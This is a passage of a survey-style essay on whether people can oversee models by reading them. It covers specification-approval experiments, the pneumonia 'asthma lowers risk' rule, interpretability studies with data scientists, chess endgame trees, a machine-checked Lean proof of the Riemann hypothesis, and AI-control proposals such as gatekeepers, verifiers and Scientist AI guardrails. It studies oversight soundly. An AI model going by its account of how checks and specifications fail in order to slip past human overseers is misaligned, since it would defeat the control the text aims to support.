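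Participants struggled partly because they misread the rules. In the practice group without feedback, 34% of the paths broke the specification, sometimes by a single time step and sometimes because the participant had ignored whole conditions. Misreading does not explain all the errors, though. Participants' paths were more likely to obey the rules when they wrongly approved an unsafe specification than when they correctly rejected one. In the wrong approvals, they had found valid winning paths but missed the losing paths that the rules also allowed.

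One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the only remaining question was whether it could fail to reach the goal in time. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for such cases, or having software find unusual paths for them to inspect. They also wonder whether lawyers or compliance officers, who look for loopholes professionally, would do better than experts in logic.

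### Asking questions about a robot

People with no training in logic did much better in a study where they used temporal logic to ask questions. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) built a system that searches recordings of a simulated self-driving car. Users choose from menus how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. They might ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another car, ends in lane 4 and at some point is no longer behind a car. The system turns the request into a temporal logic formula, which users never have to read, and plays the matching clips.

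Forty members of the public had about ten minutes of training and then answered six multiple-choice questions, which involved matching a query to a video, a query to a description, or a description to a query. Each question had four options, and participants did significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing on all six. About 90% were right on four of them. Around 90% of the errors came from confusing positions, such as "behind" and "in front of", or from misunderstanding, and often ignoring, the condition on what happens in between.

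This is consistent with the capture-the-flag results because the tasks differ. A query searches for *some* recorded clip that fits a description, while certifying a specification requires knowing that *every* path it allows is acceptable, including paths that nobody has recorded or imagined. A user may also notice and correct a badly worded query because it brings up the wrong videos, but nothing on the screen changes when someone approves an unsafe specification.

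Queries can help people find faults, though. In a second study, 13 graduate students tried to work out what made a car start driving into other cars. The car did this when it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. Four of the eight students with ASQ-IT identified this trigger exactly, compared with one of the five who watched a fixed selection of clips. The groups are too small for a firm comparison, and four of the five students with fixed clips included the right trigger among their first guesses, compared with two of the eight with ASQ-IT. The groups differed more clearly in how they worked, because students with ASQ-IT could call up the situations they suspected.

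The car's controller was a neural network, so these students were investigating a black box through its behaviour. A clip of a crash proves that the car can crash, but a search that finds no crashes shows only that the library has no matching clip.

### Judging examples instead of formulas

People may be asked to approve formulas more often now that language models can write them. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that people without expertise in formal methods find it hard to tell whether such a formula matches the intended meaning. Some proposals for overseeing capable AI also depend on people approving specifications.

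Prasad, Austen and colleagues, in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, describe a tool that spares users from reading the formulas. It starts with several candidate formulas and finds concrete examples that some of them allow and others rule out. The user accepts or rejects each example, and the tool drops candidates that conflict with these judgements. Fifty online workers, who were not expected to know temporal logic, reached the right formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in the logic wrote the right formula 43% and 44% of the time. This comparison favours the tool, because its users chose from a list that always contained a correct formula. The tool's advantage was also significant on only one of the three problems.

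The researchers also tested what happens when every candidate is wrong, using computer patterns for recognising valid dates. Of 50 people who read the patterns themselves, 32 chose one anyway and only 13 correctly rejected them all. Among people who judged examples, 66% to 70% rejected every candidate. Some of this gain may come from a greater readiness to reject. A separate test used access rules for computer systems and always included a correct candidate. In that test, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the others to reject every candidate, though they also chose the correct rules more often.

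## A fault found by reading the model: pneumonia and asthma

Most participants in the apartment and capture-the-flag experiments were members of the public doing a short task. The best-known success for readable models came instead from computer scientists and doctors examining one of their own models. Working in Pittsburgh in the mid-1990s, they found a rule that could have led hospitals to send seriously ill people home.

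### A true pattern and a dangerous rule

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models for predicting which pneumonia patients were at low risk, so that doctors could treat them at home. The researchers used the records of 14,199 patients from 78 US hospitals, with 46 facts about each patient, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. They trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients had died in hospital.

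One of the models was a set of if-then rules, such as one that predicted survival for patients under 23 whose blood oxygen was above a certain level. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, describe how the software generated a large pool of rules, then selected a subset that kept the penalty for errors low. The researchers decided how much more to penalize calling a patient who died "low risk" than calling a survivor "high risk". When they penalized the first error 30 times as heavily, the rules put 35% of the test patients in the low-risk group, and 1% of that group had died.

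Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the software learned a surprising rule, that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The modellers didn't need medical training to doubt it, and they asked the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as high-risk patients, often in intensive care. This worked so well that patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients.

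The rule was dangerous because the team planned to use the predictions to decide who needed a hospital bed. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when they receive intensive care, but 20% would die at home. A model trained on hospital records would correctly learn that asthmatic patients die less often than the average patient, and a hospital that sent them home for this reason would quadruple their death rate. Caruana points out that an insurer could safely use the same rule if it only wanted to forecast deaths under existing care.

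More testing on the same kind of data would not have exposed the problem, because a prediction of survival counts as correct even when an asthmatic patient survived because of intensive care. In their 1997 paper, Cooper and colleagues state the assumption behind this kind of test, which is that hospital patients with a very low risk of death would also have a very low risk at home. The researchers therefore knew the general weakness of their data, and the asthma rule identified a group of patients for whom the assumption was probably false.

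### Why the team rejected the neural network

The team had also trained neural networks on the same data. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team was sure these networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining a network without asthmatic patients, but they could not tell what else needed correcting. If pregnant women also received especially intensive care, for example, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team instead chose logistic regression, a readable model that gives each input a weight. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

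The team gave up little accuracy in the 1997 comparison, where the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) found a larger gap on a second set of patients, when the models predicted severe complications as well as deaths. The researchers measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had a bad outcome than to one who did not. Guessing scores 0.5. The best neural network scored 0.863 and logistic regression 0.774. However, logistic regression had scored 0.828 when it learned from 1,200 patients instead of 1,601, and the researchers suggest that its method of selecting inputs may have caused the drop. The rule learner scored 0.851, not significantly worse than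 the network.

The story rests partly on recollection. Neither the 1997 paper nor the one by Ambrosino and colleagues reports the asthma rule, and both mention asthma only as an input. Caruana, who worked on the original project, and his co-authors gave the account about twenty years later. They thank two other members of the original team for help with the data and the model, which makes a serious error less likely.

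### Finding and editing the pattern in an additive model

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 1990s data with a generalised additive model. Besides a separate contribution from each input, theirs included contributions from some pairs of inputs:

score = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

Here β₀ is a starting value, *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) is the contribution of one input and *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) is the contribution of a pair. Logistic regression is the special case in which each *f*ⱼ is a straight line and there are no pairs. In an additive model, each *f*ⱼ can be a curve of any shape, and a reader can look at it as a graph. The risk of death is then

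*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)).

A score of about −2.2 corresponds to the average risk of death in the data, roughly 10%. In the pneumonia model, being over 85 adds about 0.35 to the score, and a temperature above 41.5 °C adds at least 1. If nothing else changes the score, a patient with both has a score of about −0.85 and a risk of about 30%.

The model had 56 terms, 46 for single inputs and ten for pairs. Its AUC was 0.858, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, a black-box model that combines many decision trees. The graph for asthma showed the old pattern of lower risk for patients with the disease. Caruana and colleagues describe two ways to repair it. An expert can set the term to zero, so that asthma no longer affects the score directly, or redraw the graph so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so removing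 one does not change their average score.

The researchers also found patterns in the graphs that nobody had been looking for. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients, too, received earlier or more intensive care. The odd shape of the heart rate graph led the researchers to discover that the data contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, because the hospitals' database had stored both normal and missing values as zero.

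Deleting the asthma column and retraining the model would not reliably fix the fault. The data also include a count of how many of ten diseases a patient has, and asthma is one of the ten. Subtracting the other nine from the count shows whether a patient has asthma, so a retrained model could still use that information. Caruana recommends keeping such inputs in the data and editing the model after training.

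Editing the model is also difficult, because the hospital data cannot show how much risk asthma adds when patients stay at home. An expert who redraws the graph has to get that number from other knowledge. Test accuracy is not a reliable guide either. Caruana (2022) notes in talk slides that the model scores well on the test set partly because it has learned these patterns, so both correct and incorrect edits could lower the score.

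### What made the review work, and what it missed

Several conditions helped the Pittsburgh team. The inputs had plain medical meanings, and the fault was visible in a single rule. That rule contradicted what everyone on the team believed, so the modellers noticed it without searching. They did not have to decide within seconds. They could also ask doctors who knew how hospitals treat asthma, while the participants in the apartment experiments had no experts to ask.

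The length of the rule sets could have been a serious obstacle to reading them. The 1997 paper reports that they contained between 90 and 427 rules, with an average of 204. When several rules applied to a patient and disagreed, the model weighed them against each other. So although the asthma rule was easy to understand, a reader could not have told from it alone what the model would predict for a particular asthmatic patient.

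This case had no control group, so it doesn't show how much the readable rules helped. Someone could have changed the asthma input to a neural network from "no" to "yes" and seen the predicted risk fall. A simple script could have repeated this for every yes-or-no input and listed the results for the doctors to review. A fair test would have given one team the rules and another team such a list, then compared the faults they found.

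The number of faults that the review missed is also unknown, but it probably missed at least two. Caruana writes that the rule learner had not learned any rules about chest pain or heart disease, so the team did not discover those patterns until they saw the additive model two decades later. He believes that the neural network had learned both. If the team had relied on the rules to find the network's faults, they would have repaired the asthma pattern and left the other two in place.

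Reviewing every term also becomes impractical as models grow. In the same 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had 4,456 terms, so reading each for one minute would take about 74 hours. The paper covers only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. This can explain those predictions but could easily miss a fault that affects other patients.

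### Data scientists who explained faults away

Caruana also co-wrote *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), a study that gives reason for caution. It tested whether data scientists could use interpretability tools to find common problems. Eleven people at a large technology company examined a model that predicted from US census data whether someone earned over $50,000 a year. Six had an additive model with its graphs. The other five had a black-box model of similar accuracy with post-hoc explanations from SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction.

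The researchers had planted four faults in the data.

| Fault | What the researchers did | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Gave 10% of the high earners the average age, 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Listed federal employees under three different names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant inputs | Included education twice, in two forms | 3 of 11 |
| Arbitrary groups | Sorted weekly working hours into broad bands | 3 of 11 |

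Overall, participants noticed these faults in 11 of 44 chances, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted and the researchers had directed everyone's attention to the right input by asking about it. They did better on two more general questions. Ten saw a problem with using a model today that was trained on 1994 data, and eight recognised that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

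The first fault resembles the asthma case because it was visible in a single graph, as a spike in predicted income at age 38. One participant using the additive model remarked on the spike but accepted it, writing, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The spike may have been easier to accept than the asthma rule because it was odd but didn't contradict a firm belief. People can also invent reasons for odd results. In a follow-up survey, one data scientist thought it made sense that the model linked being widowed to higher earnings, reasoning that widowed people are more likely to inherit.

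The doctors in Pittsburgh also suggested an explanation for a surprising pattern. Their explanation was plausible and was a reason not to use the rule, but neither of Caruana's accounts describes anyone checking it against records of how the asthmatic patients had been treated. For lung disease and chest pain, Caruana and colleagues recommend investigating further before anyone edits the model.

The follow-up survey had 197 participants with experience of machine learning. Some saw the tools' normal output, and others saw a version in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. People using the additive model read the graphs more accurately than people using SHAP and found the task less demanding. They were also more doubtful than the SHAP group that the model was reasonable when the names were wrong. This is some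 of the most direct evidence that a readable model can serve reviewers better than post-hoc explanations of a black box, although the two groups saw different models and different kinds of graph.

But the doubts had little effect on decisions. Few participants in any group wrote down a specific suspicion, and scrambling the names did not significantly change how ready they thought the model was for use. Only 18% of all participants rated its readiness low, and 14% were neutral. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model with nonsensical explanations. The survey had no group without a tool, so it cannot show whether the graphs made people more willing to approve the model.

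### Equally accurate models with different graphs

A reviewer can also read a graph correctly and draw the wrong conclusion, because another model might fit the data equally well and look quite different. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020) compared methods for training additive models on real and simulated data. They found that equally accurate models could differ or even contradict each other, and that models using only a few inputs could miss patterns in the data and treat rare groups unfairly. They judged additive models built from small decision trees, the kind Caruana and colleagues used, to be the most trustworthy.

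Because the pneumonia data include a count of each patient's diseases, two additive models can have the same fault but show it in only one model's graphs. Suppose one model subtracts 0.3 from the risk score of every patient with asthma. A second model has no asthma term, but subtracts 0.3 for each disease in the count and adds 0.3 back for each of the other nine diseases. For a patient with asthma and diabetes, the first model gives −0.3. The second gives −0.6 for two diseases and +0.3 for diabetes, which is also −0.3. The two models agree on every patient, but only the first has a graph in which asthma lowers the risk. A reviewer of the second might notice that having more diseases seems to lower the risk, but would have to combine ten terms to find the cause. The reviewer also couldn't correct the fault by setting an asthma term to zero, because the second model doesn't have one.

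Training might split the effect of asthma between the asthma term and the disease count, in which case editing the asthma term would remove only part of it. An editor can check for this after the edit by changing a patient's asthma entry, updating the disease count to match, and seeing whether the total score still falls.

### Rules that programmers can correct

In the pneumonia case, people reviewed a finished model, whereas Yetiştiren, Kang and Kim (2025), in *SWIRL*, tested a system in which people correct rules while the computer is still learning them. The system helps programmers deal with bug-finding software that produces many warnings not worth acting on. The warnings in the study were mostly about code that might use an object that doesn't exist, which can crash a program.

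SWIRL uses inductive logic programming to describe groups of similar warnings:

1. The programmer labels a few warnings as interesting or uninteresting.
2. SWIRL looks for rules that cover as many of the uninteresting warnings as possible and none of the interesting ones. A rule might cover all warnings in one part of the program where the code calls a function named `getProperty`.
3. The programmer can label more warnings, or highlight a piece of code that seems important. SWIRL turns the highlighted code into a new predicate and learns the rules again.
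4. Once a rule looks right, the programmer can apply one label to every warning it covers.

The programmer therefore supplies outside knowledge as labels and predicates, and cannot rewrite a rule directly. Yetiştiren and colleagues suggest direct editing as a future improvement.

Twelve graduate students and two professional developers took part. Each spent ten minutes using SWIRL on warnings from one large project, and ten minutes on another project using a version that only listed warnings one by one. The researchers varied the order. Afterwards, participants described what the uninteresting warnings had in common.

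| Average result | SWIRL | One by one |
|---|---|---|
| Common features identified | 1.53 | 1.35 |
| Length of description | 4.6 sentences | 3.1 sentences |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Mental demand, out of 7 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

Participants inspected over 20% more warnings without SWIRL. One felt that the time spent getting the right rules had cancelled out the time saved. The reduction in mental demand was statistically significant (p = 0.043), but it was the only significant result among five workload measures, so it could easily be chance.

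The researchers did not report whether participants labelled the warnings correctly. This matters because SWIRL favours general rules that cover many uninspected warnings, and one click can dismiss them all. If a real bug matches the rule, the programmer may never look at it. The increase in confidence is therefore hard to interpret, particularly since the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study were also confident while missing most of the planted faults.

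A simulation of SWIRL had a similar limitation, because it measured how quickly the rules came to match a user's judgement, whether or not that judgement was right. Simulated users needed about 12 interactions to bring the rules into line with their own labels when they gave feedback on whole rules, and 18 when they labelled warnings one at a time. A stronger test would plant real bugs among the warnings that a tempting rule covers, and count how many of those bugs programmers dismiss with and without the rules.

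## Too large to read: chess endgame trees and a machine-checked proof

The hospital readmission model had too many terms for a full review to be practical. Two cases from outside medicine are more extreme. Around 1980, chess experts could not understand a decision tree that was correct for every position. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read in full.

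### A correct tree that chess experts could not follow

The chess tree came from ID3, a program by the computer scientist Ross Quinlan. ID3 builds a tree that fits a small sample of positions, tests it on all the others, adds some of the positions the tree got wrong to the sample and builds a new tree. A computer can list every position in an endgame with few pieces, along with its correct result, so ID3 can repeat this until the tree makes no mistakes.

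In *Transforming Rules and Trees into Comprehensible Knowledge Structures*, Gaines quotes Michie's account of one such tree. It was correct and efficient, but chess experts could make no sense of it and experienced "just a total blackout". They could still have followed the path for a single position, but they would not have understood why it led to that result.

### Splitting the problem into parts with names

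Two of Michie's students, Tim Niblett and Alen Shapiro, devised a remedy called structured induction, according to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Alen Shapiro*. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, applied it to two endgames. In the simpler one, White has a king and a pawn and Black has only a king. The method has three steps:

1. People who know the game divide the problem into smaller questions that mean something in chess, such as whether the pawn can run to the last row.
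2. ID3 learns a small tree for each question.
3. ID3 then learns a top-level tree that uses the answers to these questions as its inputs.

One of the small trees covers a pawn that is one step from the last row and not at the edge of the board. White wins if the white king can force its way next to the pawn and the position is not stalemate. The top-level tree has six yes-or-no questions, answered in turn. Black loses if any answer is yes, and otherwise the game is a draw.

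In the harder endgame, Black also has a rook, and White's pawn is one step from promotion. Shapiro allowed at most seven inputs per tree and ended with nine trees, with 108 nodes (questions and answers) in total. He also generated 50 trees without this structure. They were just as correct, averaged only 96 nodes and took about 15% less computing to run, but Shapiro did not consider them understandable. A measure that only counts a model's parts, like the cognitive window's size bound, would wrongly rank the unstructured trees as more understandable. The size of each part may matter more. Ai mentions a later system for chess endgames that limited each definition to 7±2 clauses, based on an estimate of how much people can hold in short-term memory.

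The remedy took a lot of skilled work. The first endgame required about six person-weeks, although Shapiro estimates that conventional programming could have taken several months. Four person-weeks on the second produced a solution that was 99.1% correct. Removing most of the remaining errors took another six person-weeks and further examples from the chess master Danny Kopec.

| Stage | Examples so far | Positions still wrong, out of 209,718 |
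|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1,918 |
| 2 | 181 | 227 |
| 3 | 261 | 69 |
| 4 | 364 | 15 |

Much of the knowledge in the solution came from people. With the structure they supplied, 61 well-chosen examples were enough for a perfect solution. Trees learned from the same examples without that structure classified only 72% of positions correctly, compared with 62% for always giving the more common answer. ILP similarly depends on people to choose its predicates.

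Shapiro ranked the solutions by how understandable they seemed and did not measure comprehension. He rated the trees for the harder endgame as more understandable than those for the simpler one. For the simpler endgame, the programmers had a complete database of results and often altered an input just to fix one wrong answer, which made the inputs hard to understand. For the harder one, they relied on the expert to find mistakes, so they had to keep each input close to what the expert meant.

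Software can do some of the reorganising. Gaines's method pulls out conditions that several rules share and turns rare cases into exceptions. On a small problem about prescribing contact lenses, its result had a complexity score of 6.8, compared with 14.8 for ID3's tree. But Gaines had not tested whether the score predicts what readers understand, and the method cannot supply an expert's concepts if they are missing from the data.

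### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, which are the inputs where the function equals zero. These zeros are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The hypothesis is that every zero is a complex number with real part ½, except for the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model, Claude. It was 17.5 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It came without a paper for human readers because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Only one of its roughly 175,000 files contained comments, according to Jay (2026, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*).

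Every line of Lean has an exact meaning that a trained person can read, but reading the whole proof at ten seconds a line would take about 24 working years. The Lean community certified the proof as correct the next day.

### What people read

Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof in Lean, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

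- Does the formal statement match the theorem that mathematicians have in mind?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove that statement?
- Does it exploit a bug in the checker?

The first question requires a human reader. In Buzzard's example, someone tries to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which rules out positive whole-number solutions to *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. The person forgets that Lean counts zero as a natural number, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a solution and the statement is false. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof.

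For the Riemann hypothesis, people had done this reading in advance. Loeffler and Stoll, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), wrote a formal statement for Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, before the proof existed, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted the statement, and that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

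The release also proves a more general hypothesis about a family of related functions, which required people to read new statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines these statements clause by clause. The statements cover zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1. Some of the functions also have zeros whose real part is exactly 0, so including that boundary would have made two of the statements false. A reader therefore has to notice the difference between "less than" and "less than or equal to", but has only about twenty lines to check.

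People also had to decide what to assume. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The other assumption is that the checker works. Lean checks every proof with a small program called the kernel, and Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had helped expose several bugs in the kernel and other checkers earlier in the year. The community therefore ran several checkers written by different programmers. Two of these have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is sound.

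People left everything else to machines. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent checker, nanoda, accepted the full proof in 28 minutes.

### What a shorter proof did for readers

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two editions of a rewritten proof, also produced with Claude. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code. The other is meant to be readable and has about 300,000 lines, along with explanations and guides. Volunteers trying to shrink the original had cut it by only about a fifth.

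The rewrite made checking much easier. Jay reports that the original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful machine, while the compact version takes one to two hours on an ordinary one. The theorem statements are identical, so nobody had to vet them again.

The gain in understanding is harder to judge. At ten seconds a line, a person could read the compact edition in about five working weeks. But the edition written for readers is four times as long, so Sernau's team evidently did not equate short with readable. In *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, even Dehaye (2026), a mathematician who has worked on the zeta function, does not find the proof elegant. Two days after the rewrite, volunteers had made more than 2,000 further changes to the readable edition, with almost no effect on its length.

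Rubinstein's own guide to the original proof gives some idea of how much explaining remains. The 22 November draft, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The Lean proof has no such gaps, but a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true still has to work out the ideas behind it.

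### Checking without understanding

Checking establishes that a stated property holds, but understanding why it holds also helps a person predict what would happen if something changed. The machine checks the proof, so how much people have to read for a check depends mainly on the length of the statement. This is how people could check 17.5 million lines within a day.

The unreadable chess trees also passed a complete check. A computer compared all 209,718 answers with a database to confirm that the tree gives the right result for every legal position. An expert could not have gained the same assurance by reading the tree. Shapiro's structured solution still contained 15 errors after ten person-weeks of work with expert examples, and he discovered them only when a database became available.

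However, understanding the trees helped Shapiro repair them. The trees could print the reasons for each answer in English. The database showed which answers were wrong, and the printed reasons helped him find the faulty parts. He corrected all 15 errors in under two hours.

Understanding a model can also reveal faults that checking its answers misses. Shapiro found two positions in which White had already been checkmated. The trees correctly classified them as not won, but they used rules about other dangers to the white king and never reached the rule for checkmate. Checking the trees against a database of results would never expose this, because the answers were right. In the asthma and pneumonia case, too, the predictions were accurate for hospital patients, but for a reason that would not apply at home.

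### Which oversight tasks come with a statement

A machine can check a model only if someone can state exactly what property the model must have and supply the facts needed to determine whether it does. The tasks described so far differ greatly in how well they meet these conditions.

| Task | What must hold | Can a machine check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess endgame | Every answer matches the true result | Yes |
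| Bank's rule set | No payment fits two rules with different outcomes | Yes |
| Capture the flag | Every plan that obeys the rules wins | Yes |
| Pneumonia | Patients rated low-risk would be safe at home | Not from hospital records |
| Apartment prices | The estimate is close to the sale price | Only after the sale |
| AI tutor | The tutor does not manipulate the user | Not without an agreed definition |

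Some practical software belongs with the first three tasks. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, uses Lean to prove security properties of Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may access what. According to Lean's website, the proofs are about a model of Cedar, and engineers then test whether the production code behaves like the model. The proofs do not show that a company using Cedar has written the access rules it intended.

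The pneumonia and tutor tasks lack a proof for different reasons. Doctors can say what "safe at home" means, but a proof would need facts about patients whom hospitals did not send home. The tutor's conversation contains all the facts, but people would first have to agree on where persuasion becomes manipulation.

Even an exact statement can be too long to read with confidence. Buzzard describes a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and he had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable for a theorem that mathematicians already accept, since a mistake in the definitions would probably have made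 the statement false and so unprovable.

The argument is much weaker for a safety property, because nobody knows beforehand that the system has it, and a badly worded statement may be easier to prove than the intended one. In mathematics, correct code already sometimes proves something other than the intended statement. Buzzard counts about 38 results, out of 290 from OpenAI, whose accompanying Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary.

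People can misjudge short statements too, as the errors in the capture-the-flag experiment show. Participants had minutes to judge unfamiliar rules, whereas mathematicians had agreed on what the Riemann hypothesis meant long before anyone wrote it in Lean. Some proposals for making AI safe through proof would require similar agreement about what counts as harm.

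## Proposals to oversee capable AI through readable models

Several research groups want people to oversee highly capable AI by reading something simpler than an ordinary neural network. Depending on the proposal, this would be a definition of safety, a program extracted from the network, a scientific explanation, or a network trained to be simple enough to follow.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In guaranteed safe AI, developers would have to show mathematically that a system is safe before they use it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe three components:

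- *World model*: a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs would affect the world.
- *Safety specification*: a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- *Verifier*: software that produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure, for the AI in that world model.

One example is a household robot. The specification would have to define harm to a person, and the world model would have to cover different homes and what the robot can do in them. The robot could still run on an unreadable neural network, because the proof would be about the effects of its actions.

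People would therefore have to read the specification and at least part of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to be understandable so that people can trust it, but they doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest having the verifier check a range of possible behaviour instead. For the robot, the model might allow a toddler to run in any direction up to a certain speed, without predicting what the toddler will do. Such a model is easier to read, but it may be harder to prove that the robot is safe in every case the model allows.

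A safety proof is also only as reliable as the world model it uses. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe over *n* steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, that guarantee falls to about 37% over 1,000 steps.

Dalrymple and colleagues set out a research agenda, so they report no measurements of lost capability and no tests of readers. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has since tried to put the idea into practice, with a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page. Ammann recounts in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate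 only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its actions.

The programme has changed course twice. ARIA first cancelled plans to fund a team to develop specialised AI and moved £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that frontier models had improved so quickly that he expected them to gain the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for systems that control physical processes, and the programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. Ammann, the current director, considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before. One part of the programme now studies how people can write and check specifications with AI's help.

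### Extracting programs from neural networks

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose replacing the neural network with ordinary software. They argue that networks are unusually good at learning, but that software could carry out the learned procedure just as efficiently. AI would discover the procedure, write it as code and prove that the code meets a specification. People would still control the specification, and secure hardware would run only code with a valid proof.

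Tegmark and others tested the extraction step on a small scale. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, trained small networks that read a list one item at a time and keep a running memory. Their method, MIPS, then works as follows:

1. It looks for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly on test data.
2. It simplifies the network's weights without making it less accurate.
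3. It groups the memory's states into clusters and tries to interpret these as bits or whole numbers.
4. It searches for short formulas that describe how the memory changes, and prints them as a Python program.

For adding binary numbers, the memory had four clusters, one for each combination of the current answer digit and the carry digit. The extracted program uses the familiar carrying method, and the researchers proved that it works for binary numbers of any length.

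MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of 62 tasks. The researchers had kept only tasks that a network could learn perfectly, so the 30 failures came from extracting the program. In some cases the network's memory was too noisy to read as exact numbers, and in others the network stored information in continuous quantities.

Even a correct program can be unreadable. For the task of adding the last five numbers in a list, extraction without the simplification step gave these rules, where `x` is the latest number and `y` is the answer:

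```
next_a = -b + c + 190
next_b = b - c - d - e + x + 480
next_c = b - e + 8
next_d = -b + e - x + 472
next_e = a + b - e - 187
y = -next_d + 483
```

With simplification, the program stores the last five numbers in `a` to `e` and returns `a + b + c + d + e`. Both programs are short, exact and correct, but only the simplified one has an obvious purpose. Michaud and colleagues scored the programs for accuracy and did not test whether people could understand them.

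*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) applied a similar idea to language models with up to about three billion parameters. It focused on attention heads, the parts that determine which other words a model draws on as it processes each word. A second language model was given examples of a head's behaviour and wrote short Python programs to imitate it. The researchers then replaced the heads in the original model with the best programs.

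When the researchers replaced a quarter of the heads with programs, starting with the heads the programs imitated best, perplexity rose by as little as 16% on average. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Performance on question-answering tests held up until they replaced 30% to 40% of the heads.

These figures make the explanations look more complete than they are. In two of the models, deleting the first heads did about as little damage to test scores as replacing them. Many of those heads may therefore have mattered little for the tests. The programs describe only where a head attends and leave the rest of the network unexplained. A substantial share of heads had no program that matched them well. Hayes and colleagues did not test whether people could use the programs to predict or correct a model.

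### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes an AI that explains the world but does not pursue goals in it. This "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One would generate theories to explain data, and the other would use those theories to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

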